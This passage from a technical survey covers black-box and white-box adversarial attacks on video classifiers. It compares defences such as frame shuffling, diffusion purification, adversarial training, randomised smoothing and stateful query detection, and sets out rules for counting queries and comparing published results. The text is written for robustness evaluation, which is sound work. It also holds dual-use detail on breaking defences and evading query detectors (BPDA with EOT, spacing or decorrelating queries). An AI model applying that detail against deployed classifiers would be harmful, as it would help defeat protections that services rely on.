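The probe size matters at least as much. When Qin and colleagues tuned both the probe size and the number of repeats for each attack on ResNet-50, NES failed on only 24.5% of images. The defence lowered clean accuracy from 74.9% to 73.0%. A smaller probe is the wrong response to this kind of noise, because finite differences no longer converge to the true gradient when the classifier adds its own noise to each input (*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, 2021).

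### Shuffling and smoothing over time

Hwang and colleagues proposed temporal shuffling as a defence for video classifiers. It relies on the effect of a perturbation often depending on its exact position in the clip. For each position, the defence picks a random starting frame nearby and copies a short run of frames from there. It classifies ten shuffled versions and combines the results. On videos that the undefended networks all classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 97.7% for I3D, 95.9% for SlowFast, 90.8% for X3D and 88.1% for ir-CSN.

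I3D still classified 94.1% of videos correctly under a white-box attack that ignored the shuffling. Hwang and colleagues also tried expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many random draws of the defence. I3D classified 97.6% of videos correctly under this attack, so accounting for the shuffling didn't make the attack more effective. They suggest there are too many possible frame orders for EOT to cover.

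A later test suggests instead that the attack was weak. In *VideoPure*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined EOT with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence normally but computes the gradient as if the defence left the video unchanged. Under this attack, SlowFast with shuffling classified only 3% of Kinetics-400 videos correctly, whereas Hwang and colleagues had reported 94.8% for the same kind of network on the same dataset.

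Static perturbations provide another test, because they are the same in every frame and shuffling doesn't alter them. They already fooled the undefended I3D on most videos, and shuffling may not change that by much. One-noise search directions would be the natural choice for a query attack on this defence. Averaging the scores from ten shuffles also helps the attacker, since it removes nine tenths of the noise variance.

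A temporal median filter smooths a video by replacing each pixel value with the median of the values at the same position in nearby frames. This can remove a change confined to one frame, but it leaves a static perturbation almost intact.

Plinskiy and colleagues tested both defences in VCR-Bench, along with four that alter the picture within each frame. Their defence table gives results for seven attacks on 100 Kinetics-400 videos, averaged over all models. They class I-FGSM and MI-FGSM as white-box attacks and give them a budget of 8/255. I-FGSM works much like PGD, and MI-FGSM adds momentum to it. The third attack below, by Korhonen and You, comes from work on models that rate image quality. Each cell gives the percentage of videos classified correctly. The clean accuracies are calculated from the robust accuracies and success rates.

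| Defence | Clean (calculated) | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Korhonen and You |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Frame shuffling | 74 | 5.3 | 8.8 | 24.9 |
| Temporal median | 70 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| Flip | 74 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 10.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 68 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 34.7 |
| Crop and resize | 74 | 9.2 | 16.1 | 56.0 |
| Rotation | 69 | 14.0 | 22.5 | 58.0 |

The Korhonen and You attack is almost as strong as I-FGSM against undefended models. Rotation restores most of the accuracy lost to the Korhonen and You attack, but I-FGSM still reduces accuracy on rotated videos to 14.0%, so testing with the first attack alone would overstate the defence. The temporal median lowers clean accuracy by about four points and slightly lowers accuracy under all three attacks.

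The table doesn't mark which attacks took the defence into account, and none of its seven columns covers a query-based attack, although the toolkit contains two. A query attack with a noisy gradient could easily produce a column like the last one, with large gains that disappear under a stronger attack. Plinskiy and colleagues publish more detailed results for each attack on the benchmark's website.

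### Purifying the video with a diffusion model

VideoPure tries to remove the perturbation before classification. It uses a diffusion model, a generative network trained to turn noise into realistic video:

1. Compress the video into a smaller representation, then add noise in six steps. The noise is the diffusion model's own prediction for the first frame, copied to all frames.
2. Remove the noise in six steps. Adjust each intermediate result to move it away from the submitted video while keeping neighbouring frames consistent.
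3. Convert the seven results back into videos, classify each one and return the label with the most votes.

The defended networks correctly classified between 91% and 98% of the videos that the undefended networks classified correctly. The paper's tests on the non-local network with UCF-101 show how much the measured robustness depends on the attack. These attacks all use the network's weights and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

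| Attack | Shuffling: accuracy | VideoPure: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 96% |
| PGD, ignoring the defence | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Temporal translation, ignoring the defence | 12.9% | 55.4% |
| PGD with BPDA | 12.9% | 100% |
| Temporal translation with BPDA | 9.9% | 80.2% |
| EOT with BPDA | 5.9% | 97.0% |

VideoPure's 100% accuracy under PGD with BPDA is a warning sign that the attack is not working properly. The defended network classifies only 96% of clean videos correctly, so the attack was less effective than leaving the videos unchanged. Accuracy under this attack also stayed at 100% when the perturbation budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, while accuracy under plain PGD fell from 94.1% to 73.3%. BPDA treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, but VideoPure is designed to push its output away from the input, which may be why the approximation fails.

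Jiang and colleagues also tested VideoPure with Diffattack, which computes gradients through the diffusion model, and accuracy on the same videos was 89.1%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, accuracy was 73.3% on 30 videos. They report an average accuracy under attack of 82.3% across both networks and both datasets. But robustness depends on the strongest attack, and under the strongest attack for each combination of network and dataset, accuracy was between 55% and 66%. That is far better than shuffling, but it is only an upper limit on VideoPure's true robustness.

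The VideoPure paper includes no query attacks. A query attack would not need gradients through the diffusion model, but it would have to work with coarse scores. If a service returned the share of votes, the score could only be a multiple of one seventh, so most small probes would not change it. VideoPure also took 8.5 seconds per video on one graphics card, so 10,000 queries would take almost a day. If the running time forces the tester to stop early, the defence will look stronger than it is.

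Standard purification adds random noise instead of predicted noise, so an attacker can average over the randomness. With one such method, DiffPure, the non-local network had 72.3% accuracy on UCF-101 under PGD with BPDA, but 39.6% when the attacker used EOT to average over the noise.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the current network at each training step and trains it to label the altered videos correctly. *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (Kinfu and Vidal, 2022) applies this to a 3D ResNeXt on UCF-101. Training with a perturbation budget of 8/255 raised accuracy under a white-box attack of the same size from 2.4% to 23.3%, but lowered clean accuracy from 92.3% to 64.1%. Raising the budget gradually during training gave 29.2% under attack and 61.1% on clean videos.

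Clean accuracy also falls after adversarial training outside action recognition, as *FrameShield* reports for video anomaly detection. But adversarial training adds no rounding or random draws at test time, so a query attack can estimate the gradient as usual and a high query count is easier to interpret.

Even the white-box attack needs a carefully chosen step size. Kinfu and Vidal found that PGD on video was strongest only within a narrow range of step sizes. The best step was about $0.2(\epsilon+1)$ on the 0-to-255 scale, or 1.8 for a budget of 8. A tester who copies the step size from another budget could therefore conclude that a model is robust when the attack was just badly tuned.

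They also put a denoising network in front of the classifier and trained the two together, which raised accuracy under attack to 63.8% and clean accuracy to 81.1%. But the attack targeted only the classifier, so 63.8% isn't comparable with 23.3%.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. The defence makes many copies of the video, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight guarantee for this procedure. If the top class wins on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and the runner-up on a share $p_B$, no perturbation with an L2 length below

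$$R=\frac{\nu}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the label. Here $\nu$ is again the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice, the defence estimates the two shares from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

For a video clip, the guarantee covers only very small pixel changes. With $\nu$ = 0.25, $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.01, the radius is 0.58. A perturbation that moves every value of a 16-frame clip at 112 × 112 by $\epsilon$ has a length of $776\,\epsilon$, so the guarantee covers a pixel cap of 0.00075, less than a fifth of one step in an ordinary 8-bit video file. The classifier may also withstand larger changes, but the guarantee provides no evidence about the budgets that video attacks use.

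The noise also lowers accuracy a lot. On videos that the undefended networks classified correctly, Hwang and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 75.8% to 80.9% with randomised smoothing. Denoising the copies before classifying them raised this to between 88.3% and 92.2%. In *Smooth-Reduce*, Joshi, Pham and colleagues (2022) trained a video network on noisy clips but still report that noise often led to "catastrophic decreases in accuracy". Memory limits restricted them to 1,000 noisy samples per certificate on video, compared with 100,000 on images.

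Smoothing protects less well against a query attack than adding noise once per query. Qin and colleagues point out that combining many noisy copies may give the attacker a more accurate gradient estimate, because the service has already averaged over the noise.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

A service can also detect an attack from its queries, which are nearly identical to one another, whereas ordinary users mostly submit unrelated inputs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) trained a network to measure this similarity and found that it easily detected the query attacks of the time. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a version that keeps a buffer of recent queries, raises an alarm when a new query is too similar to several earlier ones, and then clears the buffer.

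The similarity threshold is hard to set. A detector that flags loosely similar queries will also flag ordinary users, but an attacker can evade one that flags only near-copies by making the queries less alike. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) adds a second signal, which is how an attack's scores change over the sequence of queries. With both signals, the detector found all the attack sequences and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. Earlier detectors found 97% and wrongly flagged 42%.

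None of these papers appears to test video. Storing past queries would be a bigger problem for video because clips are much larger than images. Qin and colleagues note that an attacker can space queries far apart to force the service to keep a long history. Video services may also receive many harmless near-duplicates, such as re-encoded copies of a popular clip or successive clips from a fixed camera.

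A detector limits how many queries an attacker can make, but it doesn't change the classifier's response to any single video. A tester should therefore measure the classifier with the detector switched off, then report separately how many queries an attack makes before the first alarm.

### Telling robustness from a failed estimate

A white-box attack is the most informative comparison if it takes the defence into account. If it succeeds at the same perturbation budget where the query attack fails, the classifier isn't robust and the query attack failed for lack of information. A tester without the weights can put the same defence around a public network and run both attacks on that. This shows whether the defence interferes with the query attack's estimates, but not how robust the original classifier is.

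If the success rate is still rising at the query limit, the result depends on the limit as much as on the classifier. When the defence adds random noise, the tester can estimate the standard deviation of the scores, $s$, by submitting one video repeatedly. The tester can estimate the score difference between the two videos in a probe pair, $\Delta$, by comparing their average scores for a few pairs. The noise multiplies the number of pairs needed by $1+2s^2/\Delta^2$. If this factor is 3, a limit of 60,000 queries on an undefended classifier corresponds to 180,000 on the defended one.

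Raising the perturbation budget should also raise the attack's success rate. At a budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every video into the same uniform grey, so the classifier can't tell them apart. An attack that still fails on most videos at that budget is broken. A tester can usually see the problem much earlier, as with VideoPure's constant 100%.

Testing a randomised defence also requires a stricter definition of success. Suppose a defended classifier mislabels a certain clean video 5% of the time. If the tester submits that video 14 times without altering it, at least one wrong label is more likely than not, and an attack that stops at the first wrong label would be recorded as a success. The tester should instead submit the attack's final video and the clean video perhaps 100 times each, and compare how often each is mislabelled.

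To check whether randomisation protects the classifier or only adds noise to the attack, a tester who controls the classifier can fix the random seed during the attack, then test the perturbation with fresh seeds. If the perturbation still works, the randomness was only making the gradient harder to estimate. If it fails, it may have overfitted to that one seed, so the tester should repeat the attack with the loss averaged over several seeds before concluding that the defence works.

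The final test should use the defence exactly as deployed, including the number of shuffles or votes, the clip sampling, the score rounding and any re-encoding of the uploaded file, because each of these can change the result.

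## Counting queries and comparing published results

In untargeted attacks on I3D with UCF-101 videos, V-BAD averaged 3,642 queries in tests by Jiang and colleagues and 8,819 in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Both figures can be correct, because the two groups set different perturbation budgets and query limits and treated failed attacks differently. These choices can change a query count as much as switching to a better attack does, and some reverse the ranking of two attacks.

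### Failed attacks

Jiang and colleagues leave failed attacks out of the average, while Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues count them. Suppose an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of the videos, its successes take $A$ queries on average, and every failure runs to the limit $Q$. With failures counted, the average is

$$\text{ANQ}=pA+(1-p)\,Q$$

In the earlier example, the attack succeeded on 90 videos with 5,000 queries each and failed on ten at a limit of 60,000. Counting the failures raises the average from 5,000 to 10,500 queries, and this higher figure depends heavily on the limit. The same attack would average 6,000 queries at a limit of 15,000, and 34,500 at a limit of 300,000 if it still failed on the ten videos. To find the number of queries spent per adversarial video, a tester should divide all queries by the number of successes, which gives 11,667 at the limit of 60,000.

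Excluding failed attacks from the query count makes a method look more efficient when it fails on the hard videos. Jiang and colleagues ran two baselines, pixel-wise NES and a variant that assigns pixels to patches at random, in targeted attacks on CNN+LSTM. The last two columns include each failed attack as 300,000 queries, the study's limit.

| Dataset | Random patches, successes only | Pixel-wise NES, successes only | Random patches, all videos (calculated) | Pixel-wise NES, all videos (calculated) |
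|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 147,322 (45.5%) | 159,723 (60.4%) | 230,532 | 215,273 |
| HMDB-51 | 67,037 (82.4%) | 72,697 (90.2%) | 108,038 | 94,973 |
| Kinetics-400 | 109,314 (73.0%) | 117,368 (85.0%) | 160,799 | 144,763 |

Random patches need fewer queries on all three datasets by the first definition and more on all three by the second.

A low query limit also reduces the average over successful attacks, because attacks that need more queries than the limit count as failures. Zhang and colleagues found that pixel-wise NES averaged 23,531 queries against I3D on UCF-101 and succeeded on 69.2% of videos, which works out to an average of about 7,300 queries for the successful attacks alone. Jiang and colleagues reported 11,571 for the same kind of attack, although their larger perturbation budget should have made the attack easier. Their query limit was five times as high, and 98% of their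 attacks succeeded.

The median query count over all videos avoids both problems as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of them, because how far the failures lie above the median doesn't affect it. However, it gives no information about the hard videos.

### Queries outside the gradient estimate

Most attacks submit the altered video after each step to check whether the label has changed, which takes one query. Leaving this query out of the count makes little difference for V-BAD, which uses 48 queries for each estimate, but it lowers the count by a third for an attack that uses two. The motion sampler's three queries per step include the check, so comparing them with another attack's two, which leave it out, would make the other attack look more efficient when both use the same number.

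Training can use far more queries than the checks. At an assumed 100 queries per training video, the selection agents in *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* would have used about 930,000 queries on UCF-101. This adds about 230 queries per video if spread over the roughly 4,000 remaining videos, or 9,300 if spread over a test of 100 videos. By comparison, the lowest average reported for TSM on this dataset is 306 queries.

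*Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos*, which introduced AstFocus, ran one rival attack with an already trained agent, so that attack's average query counts also exclude the queries used in training. AstFocus has no separate training stage, but the researchers chose its patch size, number of frames, samples per estimate and reward weights by attacking C3D, one of the four classifiers in their main comparison, on 20 HMDB-51 videos. Someone testing an unfamiliar service would have to use queries for tuning or accept settings chosen for another model.

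For someone who owns the classifier, computing time may matter more than queries, and it can give a different order. In targeted attacks on TSM with UCF-101, AstFocus averaged 8,064 queries and 274.5 seconds per video. V-BAD used nearly twice as many queries, 15,304, but took only 201.7 seconds. (V-BAD also succeeded on only 63% of the videos, compared with 100% for AstFocus.)

### Adjusting one result for its settings

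Jiang and colleagues report an average of 3,642 queries for V-BAD on I3D, while Zhang and colleagues report 8,819. Part of the difference arises because the higher average, taken over 101 videos, counts three failed attacks as 60,000 queries each. Without those failures, it falls to about 7,250, which is still about twice the average from Jiang and colleagues.

The two papers used perturbation budgets of 0.03 and 0.05. The number of queries grows with the inverse square of the budget under the first-order estimate for pixel-capped attacks, so the smaller budget should take 2.8 times as many. The measured ratio of query counts, with failures removed, is 2.0 on UCF-101, 4.4 on HMDB-51 and 3.9 on Kinetics-400. The budget explains much of the difference between the two papers, but a factor of about 1.5 in either direction remains unexplained. Each group trained its own I3D, drew its own videos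 and ran V-BAD separately, and any of these could account for the remaining difference.

An adjustment like this can show that two results are consistent, but it's too rough to rank two attacks whose query counts differ by less than a factor of two.

### How the order reverses

These are the settings for untargeted attacks in the four studies that compare the best-known methods:

| Study | Cap on each pixel value | Query limit | Failures counted | Classifiers | UCF-101 videos |
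|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.05 | 300,000 | No | I3D, CNN+LSTM | 101 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.03 | 60,000 | Yes | I3D, TSN2D | 101 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.039 | 60,000 | Yes | C3D, SlowFast, TPN, I3D | 101 |
| AstFocus paper | at least 0.028 (inferred) | 15,000 | Yes | C3D, TSN, TSM, SlowFast | 100 |

The inferred cap is based on the motion sampler's mean change of about 7.3 steps out of 255, since the mean can't exceed the cap. Clip lengths also differ. Jiang and colleagues used 32 frames on UCF-101 and 64 on Kinetics-400, while Li and colleagues used 16.

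Each row below shows untargeted results from one study on UCF-101, with the average number of queries and the success rate:

| Study and classifier | V-BAD | Motion sampler | GEO-TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, I3D | 8,819 (97.0%) | 4,748 (98.0%) | – |
| Li and colleagues, I3D | – | 7,400 (94.4%) | 4,887 (97.4%) |
| AstFocus paper, TSM | 2,803 (84%) | 5,187 (83%) | 3,782 (88%) |

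The first two rows together suggest that GEO-TRAP is the best of the three and V-BAD the worst. The last row puts V-BAD first.

Splitting the averages in the last row into successes and failures shows how this can happen. V-BAD's failures contribute 2,400 queries to its average of 2,803, so its successes took about 480 queries each. GEO-TRAP's successes took about 2,250 and the motion sampler's about 3,180. V-BAD fooled the classifier quickly on most videos and failed on the rest, while GEO-TRAP was slower but failed less often.

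A higher limit would raise V-BAD's average more than GEO-TRAP's. If neither attack fooled any further videos, their averages would be equal at a limit of about 39,500 queries. At 60,000, V-BAD would average about 10,000 queries and GEO-TRAP about 9,200, so changing the limit alone could reverse their order. In practice both would fool some more videos, and the averages would be equal at a different limit.

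The same calculation still leaves the motion sampler behind V-BAD, because it needed more queries when it succeeded and failed slightly more often. Its lead in the tests by Zhang and colleagues must have another cause, perhaps the classifiers. TSM is built on an image network, so V-BAD's image models may suit it better than they suit I3D.

### Copied baselines

The figures in the TSM row also appear in *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, but they probably don't come from a second experiment. For the seven earlier attacks that both papers cover, all 56 untargeted results (on four classifiers and two datasets) match the AstFocus paper in query count, success rate and mean change, including GEO-TRAP's suspicious repeated average of 3,782.

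Ramesh Babu and colleagues set a limit of 10,000 queries, but six of the averages they list for earlier attacks exceed it, the highest being 14,160. No average can exceed an enforced limit. The figures their paper shares with the AstFocus paper almost certainly come from the AstFocus paper, where the limit was 15,000.

The two papers therefore provide only one measurement of these seven attacks. The new attack was also tested on a different sample of videos. The AstFocus paper drew 100 videos from UCF-101 and 50 from HMDB-51, while Ramesh Babu and colleagues used 30% of each dataset. The C3D weights may differ too. Ramesh Babu and colleagues say they took all four models from MMAction2, a public collection of video networks, but the AstFocus paper took C3D from elsewhere because MMAction2 offered C3D weights only for UCF-101.

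Copying published baseline results saves a lot of work and is reasonable when the videos, weights, limits and counting rules all match. Here several of them differ, so the gap between the new attack and the old ones partly reflects differences in how they were tested.

### How much 100 videos can show

Most of these studies attack one video per class, or 51 videos on HMDB-51, 101 on UCF-101 and 400 on Kinetics-400. If every attack succeeds, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 93.0% with 51 videos, 96.4% with 101 and 99.1% with 400. Two attacks with perfect scores on HMDB-51 could therefore differ by several percentage points on a larger sample.

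Lower success rates are less certain. V-BAD's 84 successes in 100 against TSM give an interval of about 76% to 90%, and GEO-TRAP's 88 give 80% to 93%.

Average query counts are even noisier, because each failure adds so many queries. In the example with ten failures at 60,000 queries, the average of 10,500 has a standard error of 1,650, even though every success takes exactly 5,000. One more failure would raise the average by 550. For the attacks on TSM, V-BAD and GEO-TRAP differ by less than 1.5 standard errors if the two samples are treated as independent. V-BAD's lead in 10 of the 12 untargeted comparisons in the AstFocus paper is better evidence than any single comparison.

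Testing both attacks on the same videos removes much of this noise, since a hard video is often hard for both. To compare success rates, the tester counts the videos on which only one attack succeeded. An exact paired test (McNemar's test) needs a difference of at least six videos to reach the usual 5% level. If one attack succeeds on six videos where the other fails, and the reverse never happens, the p-value is 3%. GEO-TRAP and V-BAD differ by four videos on TSM, so the difference between their success rates can't reach the 5% level, whichever videos each attack succeeded on.

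To compare query counts, the tester can record which attack needed fewer queries on each video. If only one attack succeeds, it counts as needing fewer, and if both fail, the video is a tie. To compute a confidence interval for the ratio of two averages, the tester can resample the videos with replacement a few thousand times and recompute the ratio each time. Each resample should keep both attacks' results for a video together.

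### Seeds and videos

Repeated runs show how much an attack's own randomness affects its results. In the five targeted runs by Li and colleagues, the standard deviation between runs was 26% of the mean for GEO-TRAP and 9% for the motion sampler. The new target classes drawn for each run add to this spread.

The AstFocus paper found a spread of only 4% over five untargeted runs on 20 HMDB-51 videos and left it out of its main tables for that reason. But repeating an attack on the same videos can't show how the results would differ on other videos. Against C3D, AstFocus averaged 2,227 queries on those 20 videos and succeeded on all of them. On the 50 HMDB-51 videos in the main test, it averaged 3,628 and succeeded on 92%. The 20 videos were also used for tuning, which probably explains part of the gap.

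For a fixed number of attacks, adding videos usually narrows the interval more than repeating seeds does, because new videos average out variation both between videos and between seeds. A few repeated seeds are still necessary to tell a hard video from an unlucky seed, and to check whether a second run would reverse the ranking of the two methods.

### VCR-Bench

A shared benchmark removes many of these differences. VCR-Bench, by Plinskiy and colleagues, includes 30 classifiers and 14 attacks. The main experiments use the same 100 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 videos, with a random seed of 42 and deterministic clip sampling. Each classifier keeps its own preprocessing. White-box attacks get a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 20 steps, while black-box attacks get 200 steps. The software records the settings of every run and the prediction, distortion, running time and memory use for each video.

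The published table covers 19 classifiers, with results averaged over attacks. Here are nine of them:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy under attack | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 80.0% | 49.5% | 40.4% | 18.9 |
| TSM | 63.1% | 54.9% | 28.5% | 14.7 |
| TSN | 67.8% | 58.4% | 28.2% | 16.2 |
| Video Swin | 74.8% | 62.0% | 28.4% | 13.5 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.1% | 66.0% | 28.6% | 12.7 |
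| TimeSformer | 75.2% | 66.1% | 25.5% | 13.3 |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 27.0% | 12.5 |
| ActionCLIP | 66.9% | 72.4% | 18.5% | 20.0 |
| R(2+1)D | 47.0% | 76.9% | 10.8% | 15.7 |

UniFormerV2 has the highest clean accuracy of the 19 classifiers, but attacks on it succeed more often than attacks on the much older TSN and TSM. The ranking of classifiers can also depend on whether they are compared by attack success rate or by accuracy under attack. Attacks succeed less often on TSM than on VideoMAEv2, but the two have almost the same accuracy under attack because VideoMAEv2 has higher clean accuracy.

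TAdaFormer stands out on both measures. For a single attack on about 80 correctly classified videos, a success rate near 50% has a 95% interval of about 11 percentage points either way. Averaging over attacks doesn't remove the uncertainty from using the same 100 videos. TAdaFormer's lead over UniFormerV2 is large enough to be convincing for these attacks, but its lead over TSM in success rate could be due to chance.

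Attacks on TAdaFormer used 18.9 steps on average, so many of them probably ran to a limit of 20. More steps might have raised their success rate. Plinskiy and colleagues themselves warn that a model can appear robust because attacks on it stopped too early.

The table is much less useful for judging query efficiency. No classifier's average exceeds 20 steps, so the 200-step black-box attacks probably contributed little or nothing to the table. It also reports steps rather than queries. Two hundred steps would take 200 queries for Square Attack, 400 for GEO-TRAP's gradient estimator without success checks, and 9,600 for an attack like V-BAD that uses 48 per estimate. On Kinetics-400, GEO-TRAP averaged 1,646 to 3,962 queries in the AstFocus paper's untargeted tests, so a limit of 200 steps would end many of its attacks too soon.

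VCR-Bench's 14 attacks don't include V-BAD, the motion sampler or AstFocus, so the benchmark can't yet settle the disagreement about how they rank. Its design allows new attacks, and adding these three with a query counter would be the most direct way to settle it.

### A procedure for a fair test

1. Fix the classifier's weights, clip sampling and returned scores. Draw the test videos at random from those that it classifies correctly.
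2. Tune every attack on separate videos, with the same number of tuning queries for each.
3. Place a counter directly in front of the classifier, so that it records every submission, including success checks, frame rankings and searches for a starting video.
4. Give all attacks the same videos, target classes, perturbation budget and query limit. Run each with at least three seeds.
5. Save each successful video in the format that the service accepts, load it again, and confirm the wrong label and the size of the change.
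6. Compare the attacks video by video, and give intervals for the differences.

The query limit should be high, because results for lower limits can be read from the same run. Let $S(q)$ be the share of videos on which the attack has succeeded within $q$ queries. Plotting $S(q)$ against $q$ gives the success rate at every limit up to $Q$, and the average with failures counted is

$$\text{ANQ}=\sum_{q=0}^{Q-1}\big(1-S(q)\big)$$

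This is the area above the curve. Two attacks can have equal averages and very different curves, and a reader with a budget of 500 queries needs the left end. (An attack that plans its steps around the limit needs a separate run for each one.)

### What a report must state

- The classifier, the source of its weights and its clean accuracy on the same clips.
- The clip length, the frame spacing, and how many clips one query scores.
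- The outputs that the attack can see, and how the service rounds them.
- The norm, the perturbation budget and the range of valid pixel values.
- The query limit, and whether the average includes failures at that limit.
- All queries spent on training and tuning, separate from the attack itself.
- The number of videos, how the tester chose them, and the number of seeds.
- The success rate with its confidence interval, and the median number of queries.
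- Success as a function of queries, at least at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries and at the limit.
- Which baseline results come from new runs and which from earlier papers.
- A file with the outcome and query count for every video and seed, so that others can apply a different limit or counting rule.
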